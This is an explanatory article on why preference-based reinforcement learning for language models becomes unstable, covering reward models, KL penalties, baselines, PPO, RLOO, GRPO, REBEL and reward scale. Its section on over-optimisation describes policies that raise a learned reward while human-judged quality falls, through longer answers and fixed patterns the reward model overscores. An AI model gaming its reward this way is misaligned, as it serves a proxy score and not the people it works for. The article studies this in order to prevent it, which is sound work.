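# Training instability in preference-based reinforcement learning and how policy updates are kept stable

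## How do human preferences become an update to a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Some developers have an AI system make the comparisons instead but otherwise follow the same procedure. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and other companies have trained their chat assistants the same way. However, RLHF training is unstable. A run can improve for a while and then collapse, make no progress, or produce answers that score better and better while readers like them less. These failures arise from the calculations that turn a comparison into a change in the model's weights.

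A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a full response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An update changes $\theta$, and its only effect is to move probability from some responses to others.

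### From comparisons to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. They used comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for training the agent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

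*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations written by people, on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores each response with a single number. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring responses, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

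The link between rankings and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. It makes the probability that someone prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

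To fit the reward model, one takes each pair in which a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the preferred response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the one case and 0.73 in the other.

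This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Researchers therefore set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs. A single correction of this kind doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. One prompt's responses may score around 2 and another's around 9 without the second set being any better.

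The reward model's scores are also often wrong. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Some of these errors occur because people disagree with one another, so no model could eliminate them.

### The objective

Before reinforcement learning starts, engineers freeze a copy of the policy and keep it as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then train the policy to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that copy:

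$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and it equals zero when the two models agree. Since the penalty is an average over the same responses as the reward, one can fold it into the reward of each response:

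$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy is now twenty times as likely as the reference model to give a response, that response's score falls by $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$. The score rises slightly if the policy has become less likely than the reference model to give the response.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a text was positive or vivid, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) call the penalty crucial in *Back to Basics*, because text loses coherence when training maximises the learned reward without it.

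### The policy gradient

Take one prompt and treat the whole response as a single action. The expected reward is a sum over every possible response, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R(y)$, and nobody can compute it, because there are far too many responses. One can sample from the policy, however, and a small identity turns the gradient into something that samples can estimate. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so

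$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

When $R$ includes the KL penalty, it depends on $\theta$, but the extra term in the gradient averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, as explained below. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The method samples a response, scores it, and changes the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same score multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, whether the token is good or bad.

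The estimate is right on average but can be far off on any one sample. Suppose the policy has only two possible responses, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of A at $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and $p$ is currently 0.5. The true gradient is $p(1-p)(11-10) = 0.25$, a small push towards A. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, so sampling A gives an estimate of $+5.5$ and sampling B gives $-5.0$, a large push towards whichever response was sampled. These average to 0.25, but each is at least twenty times too large, and the estimate from B, which is sampled half the time, points the wrong way.

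Now subtract a fixed number, a baseline $b$, from the reward. With $b = 10.5$, a sample of A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a sample of B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. Every sample is now exactly right. The expected gradient has not moved, and this holds for any baseline whatever:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

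The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount has no effect. The proof requires factoring $b$ out of the sum, so $b$ may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response.

No baseline will remove all the noise from the gradients of a real policy with billions of weights, but the example isolates a source of noise specific to learned rewards, which is their arbitrary zero point. A reward model that scored A and B as 1 and 0 would express the same preference as one that scored them 11 and 10, but without a baseline its gradients would be much less noisy. The zero point doesn't change the average update, only how much individual updates vary around it. The difference $R - b$, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected.

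### Estimating the advantage

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a value function, a network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so each token gets its own advantage. (PPO also clips its updates to limit how far they move the policy.) This takes a lot of memory because the policy, reference model, reward model and value function must all be loaded at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their weights alone take about 56 gigabytes. The predictions also help only when they are accurate. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward learned from preferences, the reward it reached fell steadily as they made PPO rely more on the predictions. They argue that a pre-trained model starts out so competent that its gradients have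 fairly little noise, so reducing that noise isn't worth the added bias. Their results show training reward rather than quality, which makes them less conclusive than they seem, but they do explain why many researchers looked for a simpler method.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, doesn't use a value function. It samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the average reward of the other $k-1$. A response's own reward isn't part of its baseline, so the condition above holds and the estimate stays unbiased.

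*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and applied it to mathematics questions, using a trained reward model and 64 sampled responses per question. GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the responses to that question, and divides by their standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the loss. *DeepSeekMath* argues that because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, their scores are best interpreted by making the same kind of comparison.

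The group average includes the response's own reward, which strictly breaks the rule for baselines. The damage is trivial. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, shows, subtracting the group average gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(k-1)/k$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes more, as four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 make plain:

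| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Adding 100 to all four rewards changes neither column, so both methods automatically cancel the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, whereas PPO's value function has to learn it. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the RLOO column ten times larger but leaves the GRPO column unchanged.

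### What counts as stable training

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines training as stable when both the training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. The definition was written for mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a checker compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. It also applies to preference training, but a reward model's score is only a prediction of what one wants, while a checker's reward is very close to it. Confirming that benchmark scores are improving therefore takes separate work, which is easy to skip.

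A run can fail to meet the definition in different ways. The gradients may swing or explode, and the example with rewards of 11 and 10 is a mild case of this. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert warns that batches with uniformly high or low rewards can produce unusually large gradients unless one standardises the advantages first. A value function that starts with bad predictions can also make early PPO training chaotic.

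Learning may also stall. If all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. In GRPO, the standard deviation is then also zero, which causes a division by zero unless the code guards against it. Noise can also obscure a signal that does exist. Lambert, citing 2026 work by Beukman and colleagues, writes that plateaus in PPO often come from noisy estimates that only more samples will resolve.

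In over-optimisation, the learned reward rises while quality, as judged by people or an independent measure, falls, so training looks successful if you track only the reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a run of plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward learned from human preferences. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed, but neither human evaluators nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The signs of this were longer responses, a marked shift in KL divergence from the reference model, and a drop in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token.

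Engineers therefore watch several quantities at once. Lambert offers the numerical thresholds below as illustrations that vary with the model and the task. Gradient norm has no comparable range because its size depends on the model and how the code averages the loss.

| Quantity | What it shows | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Whether responses score higher with the reward model | Spikes, oscillation, a plateau |
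| KL divergence from the reference model | How far the policy has moved from its starting point | A jump above 10, or no movement from 0 |
| Entropy | How varied the policy's choice of next token still is | A crash towards 0 |
| Gradient norm | How large a change the current batch calls for | Sudden spikes, or values near 0 while reward is flat |
| Response length | Whether scores may be rising because answers are getting longer | Growth that never levels off |

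The rows are more informative in combination than alone. Flat reward with a gradient norm near zero suggests that the responses to each prompt are all getting the same score. Rising reward with fast-growing KL divergence and increasingly long answers suggests over-optimisation, and the quickest way to check is to read some of the answers.

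## Why does the scale of a learned reward matter?

A reward model trained on comparisons gives every response a score, and the policy gradient reinforces a response twice as strongly if it scores twice as far above the baseline. The comparisons only partly justify this, because they don't determine where zero is, and they determine the size of the gaps between scores only where labellers disagree with one another.

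### What comparisons determine

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \delta(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it is the same for two reward models whose scores differ by a constant for each prompt. More data therefore can't distinguish the two models, and comparing scores across prompts is meaningless.

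Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, while training a model to answer equally well whatever race or gender a prompt mentions. One of their methods brings the average rewards under two versions of a prompt closer together, but the difference between those averages may only be a difference in $\delta$. They therefore added a method that scores both sets of answers under the same prompt.

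The size of a gap does mean something. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}$$

A response that labellers prefer 73% of the time should score 1 point higher than the alternative, rising to 2.2 points if they prefer it 90% of the time and 4.6 if they prefer it 99% of the time. This gap measures how consistently labellers choose the response, not how much better it is. An answer with a typo might lose to a clean copy 99 times in 100, even though nobody minds the typo much. An answer with a subtle medical error might lose only 60% of its comparisons, a gap of 0.4, because many labellers miss the error. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this fixed link between preference rates and reward gaps may not suit policy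 training, and proposes a separate scaling factor for each pair.

Disagreement among labellers limits the scale of the learned reward. If labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 between the two responses gives an average loss of 0.58. Doubling the gap raises the average loss to 0.66, because the loss on the 27% of labels that favour $y_2$ rises by more than the loss on the rest falls.

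Now suppose that the reward model ranks every training pair correctly, which is much easier when each pair has only one label. Call the gaps $m_i$, all of them positive, and multiply every score by $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{-c\,m_i}\big)$$

If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying its rewards by a larger constant $c$ lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite $c$ minimises the total. A gap of 1 between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 5 gives 0.007 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. The final scale then depends on the learning rate, any regularisation and when training stops. Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically while one spreads its scores five times as widely as the other.

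*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related drift in practice. Bradley–Terry training spreads out the sizes of the model's hidden states (the internal vectors from which it computes scores) too widely, which the paper links to over-optimisation. To curb extreme scores, the paper adds a penalty that pushes the rewards in each batch to sum to zero. In RLOO training with 8-billion-parameter reward models, this penalty cut the length of responses by 40% and added 7% to the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero, but did not find it worthwhile and left it out of the default setup.

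### Effects on the policy

The policy gradient is an average of $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the gradient by 10. With plain gradient ascent, each step is then ten times longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that extremely large advantages can make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones can make updates vanish.

The reward gap between responses also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely responses, with rewards that differ by 1 for the first prompt and by 10 for the second. The formula from the earlier example with responses A and B, $p(1-p)$ times the gap, gives gradients of 0.25 and 2.5. In a batch of these two prompts, the second contributes 91% of the total gradient magnitude. If the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 10 means that labellers would almost always prefer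 the same response, so the batch mostly trains the policy on a preference that is already obvious. That might be acceptable if obvious differences were also the important ones, but nothing in the loss implies that they are.

The scale of the reward also changes how much the KL penalty counts. For any positive $c$,

$$c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

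A short formula gives the size of this effect. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 99.995% of the time if they differ by 10. The larger gap also raises the KL divergence from the reference model from 0.11 to 0.69, which is almost the maximum for two equally likely responses. With a gap of 10, raising $\beta$ to 10 brings the probability back to 73%. If labellers split 73 to 27, and the gap of 10 is an artefact of how long the reward model trained, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy almost always gives a response that labellers only mildly prefer.

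Real runs stop well short of this optimum, where a gap of 1 would give odds of about 500 million to one with $\beta$ at a typical value of 0.05. The equivalence between $c$ and $\beta$ still applies during training, because every gradient combines the same two terms in the same proportions.

An inflated reward scale thus accidentally weakens the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that some RLHF runs on Pythia, a family of open language models, eventually over-optimised after the researchers relaxed the KL coefficient. PPO kept the KL divergence between successive policies small even in these runs. Limiting the size of each update does not prevent over-optimisation if enough updates move the policy in the wrong direction.

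### Does scale by itself cause instability?

The argument about step length has a hole in it, because hardly anyone trains language models with plain gradient ascent. The usual optimiser is Adam, or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and takes a step proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

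where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is ten times larger, $m$ grows tenfold, $v$ grows a hundredfold and its square root tenfold, so the step stays the same. Many training runs also clip the gradient norm, which means shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length without changing its direction. (PPO's clipping of probability ratios is a different operation.) Between them, these two tools cancel most of the effect of a constant factor. A claim that large rewards cause instability simply because they make large gradients is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

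However, Adam does not correct for differences in scale between prompts, because it works on the gradient of the whole batch, in which the prompt with the gap of 10 already outweighs the prompt with the gap of 1 by ten to one. Clipping the norm shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so it does not change this ratio.

Adam also works poorly when the scale changes during training. With the usual settings, $v$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps, while $m$ averages over the last ten. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within twenty updates and are still about 60% too large after 500. Noise in real gradients makes this jump smaller, and norm clipping limits it if the threshold is close to the usual norm. After a sudden fall in scale, steps stay too short for hundreds of updates.

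Reward scale also affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, even with Adam. Multiplying the reward alone by 10 changes the direction of the sum of the reward and penalty gradients, and Adam cannot undo this by rescaling the sum. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty towards a reference policy in 2026, so this applies to most runs. Standardising rewards removes their raw scale but also changes the balance, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $s$.

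A large constant factor in the reward is a problem mainly because it makes $\beta$ uninterpretable. A $\beta$ of 0.05 that works with one reward model may be far too small for another that has learned the same preferences on a wider scale, and the engineer will see only that the policy drifts too fast.

### Distortions from the reward model's training

So far, the gaps have at least reflected how consistently labellers choose, plus an unknown overall factor. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that the way reward models learn favours some pairs over others. A standard reward model computes its score from the last hidden state $h$ of a language model, using a linear layer: $r = w \cdot h + b$. For one comparison, with $d$ the winner's lead over the loser, the length of the loss gradient with respect to $w$ is

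$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the prediction error, and it should control how much the model learns from the pair. The other factor is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the losing response 1 point higher than the winner in two comparisons, so the error is 0.73 in both. If the representations are 1 unit apart in one pair and 10 units apart in the other, the gradients are 0.73 and 7.3. There is no such exact formula for the rest of the network, but Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound with the same two factors.

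The effect gives subtle comparisons smaller gradients. The network represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, but it represents two programs that differ by one logical error in almost the same way. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by prediction error, gradients still grew steadily with the distance between the two representations. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses, pairs in the reasoning category were the closest together and had the smallest gradients.

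The reward gap $d$ between a preferred and a rejected response equals $w \cdot (h_w - h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the network's representations of the two responses. The gap therefore can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between $h_w$ and $h_l$. If the network represents two responses almost identically, the gap will be small, however consistently people prefer one of them. A decisive logical error may then influence policy training less than a difference in tone does.

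Xie and colleagues' fix, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by that pair's distance and multiplies it by a moving average of distances over recent batches. They trained reward models from two base models (with 2 and 3 billion parameters) on two preference datasets. NormBT raised reasoning accuracy in all four combinations, by 3.3 to 7.6 points, and overall accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Some categories got worse, and in one combination, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. Without the moving average, overall accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter model was 67.8%, below the 72.3% of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

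Gradient-norm clipping raised that baseline only to 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for NormBT, as expected, since clipping doesn't change the proportions between pairs. Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty didn't change the baseline's accuracy. Accuracy is a slightly unfair test of the penalty, because it depends only on which response scores higher, while an inflated scale does its damage later, in policy training. The same limitation applies to NormBT's result. Xie and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of up to 402 sampled responses, and a larger reward model rated NormBT's picks higher, but choosing the top response doesn't depend on the size of the gaps either. Their main experiments don't include reinforcement learning, so it is still uncertain whether NormBT makes policy training more stable.

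### Training on differences

If only reward differences within a prompt carry information, an algorithm could use those differences alone. PPO's updates can also depend on the offset shared by all of a prompt's rewards, because its value function has to learn that offset. Wu and colleagues show that equivalent reward functions can therefore produce different updates. For example, if the value function initially predicts 0 for a prompt, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of 1 and 0, while the equivalent rewards of 9 and 8 give advantages of 9 and 8, which push strongly toward raising the probability of both responses.

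Their alternative, Pairwise PPO, samples two responses to each prompt. Start from the policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline, estimate that baseline with the other response, and average over the two ways of assigning the roles. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

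Any $\delta(x)$ cancels in the reward difference, so equivalent reward functions give identical updates. A factor $c$ remains in the difference, so Pairwise PPO still has every problem with scale described above. The method needs no value function. Its full version adds a form of clipping and probability ratios, which let it reuse samples from a slightly older policy.

Wu and colleagues tested Pairwise PPO with rewards learned from human preferences, on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dataset of questions to an assistant, using models of 1 and 6 billion parameters. On the assistant questions, it reached higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 57% of the time. The gain may not come from shift invariance, because Pairwise PPO also drops the value function and treats each response as a single action, and either change could explain it. Without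 the ratios and clipping, the formula above is RLOO with two samples per prompt.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn the reward difference into a target for the policy to hit. They begin with the best policy for a single update that maximises reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. It has the same exponential form as before, with $\pi_t$ in place of the reference model. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from the other removes the normalising constant, which nobody can compute, and leaves

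$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

REBEL minimises the squared difference between the two sides. With $\eta = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, it trains the policy until the odds of $y$ against $y'$ have grown by a factor of 2.7. The gradient for that pair is then zero, so each pair has a stopping point, which an ordinary policy gradient lacks.

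Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with other methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using learned reward models and GPT-4 as the judge. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO's, though REBEL's KL divergence was slightly higher. At 6.9 billion parameters, the two were about equal, at 78.1% for REBEL and 77.6% for PPO, but the PPO figure came from another paper.

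A more informative comparison is with an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. In this version, the reward model picks the better response in each pair, but training ignores the size of the gap between their rewards. Online DPO scored 63.1% at 2.8 billion parameters, seven points below REBEL, and was eight points below REBEL at 1.4 billion. The loss functions also differ, but the result suggests that the reward gaps contain useful information despite their flaws.

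REBEL's answer to the scale problem is to expose it as a setting. Multiplying the whole reward by $c$, KL penalty included, has the same effect as multiplying $\eta$ by $c$, apart from a constant factor in the loss that AdamW cancels. Gao and colleagues' test of different values of $\eta$ on the 2.8-billion-parameter model is therefore also a test of reward scale:

| Measure | $\eta = 0.3$ | $\eta = 0.7$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 2$ |
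|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 55.5% | 59.9% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Reward-model score | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |

Scale mattered a great deal in these runs even though they used AdamW, because here the reward's scale sets the target as well as the length of the gradient. A higher $\eta$ should let the policy move further, yet the KL divergence in the last column fell by almost half, so the table is better evidence that training is sensitive to scale than of any particular relationship between the two.

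Gao and colleagues recommend $\eta = 1$ and write that it gave the best results in all their experiments, but their own list of settings contradicts this. When they trained a Llama 3 model on the raw scores of a different reward model, ArmoRM, they set $\eta$ to 1,000,000 in the first round, then 10,000, then 100. At 1,000,000, even a reward gap of 0.01 sets a target of 10,000 for the change in log-odds. No policy gets near that target, so the loss has no effective stopping point and behaves like Pairwise PPO's gradient without the clipping. The run still went well, and one round raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 48.3%. But the range of settings, from 1 to 1,000,000, suggests that a raw reward score means little outside its own reward model.

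Neither Pairwise PPO nor REBEL has become standard. The reinforcement learning chapter of Lambert's textbook, in its November 2026 version, has sections on REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO, GRPO and two newer algorithms, but none on either method. Shift invariance became common anyway, because RLOO and GRPO also compare responses to the same prompt. It removes only errors that affect all of those responses equally. Demir and colleagues found that a widely used reward model, Skywork, scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO cancels the part of that bonus that all responses to a prompt share. But the bonus was larger for responses that the policy had written for those prompts, and this difference between responses remains in the advantages.

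## Does high reward variance harm training or help it?

Standard advice in reinforcement learning is to reduce variance, yet a policy learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all score the same. The advice and the objection concern different quantities, because researchers use the word "variance" for all of these:

- reward variance, the spread of rewards over the responses that the policy gives to one prompt
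- between-prompt variance, the spread of the prompts' average rewards
- gradient variance, the amount by which the estimated gradient changes from one random sample of responses to the next.

Gradient variance harms training, and both kinds of spread in the rewards can increase it. But the policy also learns from reward variance.

### How spread in the rewards becomes noise in the gradient

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 101 and 99. The single-sample gradient for the first response's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability, is the sampled reward times $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, as in the earlier example with rewards of 11 and 10. It is therefore either 50.5 or −49.5, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2,500. With a baseline of 100, both samples give exactly 0.5, so the gradient's variance falls to 0, while its mean and the reward variance of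 1 stay the same.

If a second prompt has two responses with rewards of 1 and −1, its reward variance is also 1. The two prompts' average rewards are 100 and 0, so the between-prompt variance is 2,500. A single baseline of 50 for the whole batch leaves a gradient variance of 625 on each prompt. Separate baselines of 100 and 0, as in RLOO and GRPO, reduce this gradient variance to zero.

More generally, write $\mu(x)$ for a prompt's average reward and $\Gamma(x)$ for the average squared length of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. If that length is unrelated to the reward, the average squared length of the gradient estimate is

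$$\Gamma(x)\left[\mathrm{Var}_y[R(x,y)] + \big(\mu(x) - b\big)^2\right]$$

In the example, $\Gamma$ is 0.25, and without a baseline the formula gives $0.25 \times (1 + 100^2) = 2{,}500.25$, which is the variance of 2,500 plus the square of the mean gradient. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with $b = \mu(x)$ and calls the result the gradient's variance. Strictly, this result also includes the square of the mean gradient, so in the example it is 0.25 although the variance is 0.

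Between-prompt variance is large in real reward models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated that it made up 34% to 64% of the score variance in six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The share was about zero in the human ratings. Three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than comparisons, so the per-prompt offset that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free can't be the only cause.

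These offsets do carry some information in practice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30% of responses across many prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the human ratings of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets can therefore help with filtering data, but a policy gradient can't use them because it only moves probability between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt therefore removes nothing the gradient could use.

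### What a baseline can't remove

A baseline removes noise that comes from an offset shared by all scores, but it can't correct errors in individual scores. Suppose a policy uses two styles of answer equally often, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the reward model's errors add a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 to each score. Even with the ideal baseline, which is 0 here, the gradient estimate from each response for the first style's logit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 64 responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, which is still half the mean.

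Rare extreme scores are worse, because the baseline spreads their effect to other responses to the same prompt. Suppose eight responses all deserve a score of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives one of them 50. RLOO then gives that response an advantage of 50 and each of the others −7.1, so training lowers the probability of seven responses whose scores were correct.

The baseline is also an estimate, so it adds variance. With $k$ responses per prompt and a reward variance of $\sigma^2$, an RLOO advantage has a variance of $\sigma^2 k/(k-1)$, which is twice the reward variance for two responses and 1.14 times for eight. Lambert attributes the high gradient variance of plain policy gradients to the small number of sampled responses, and adds that sparse rewards of 0 and 1 make it worse.

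### Too little reward variance

Suppose now that noise isn't a problem because one can compute the exact gradient. Training can still stall. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \big\rVert \le 6LJ\; \mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)]^{1/3}$$

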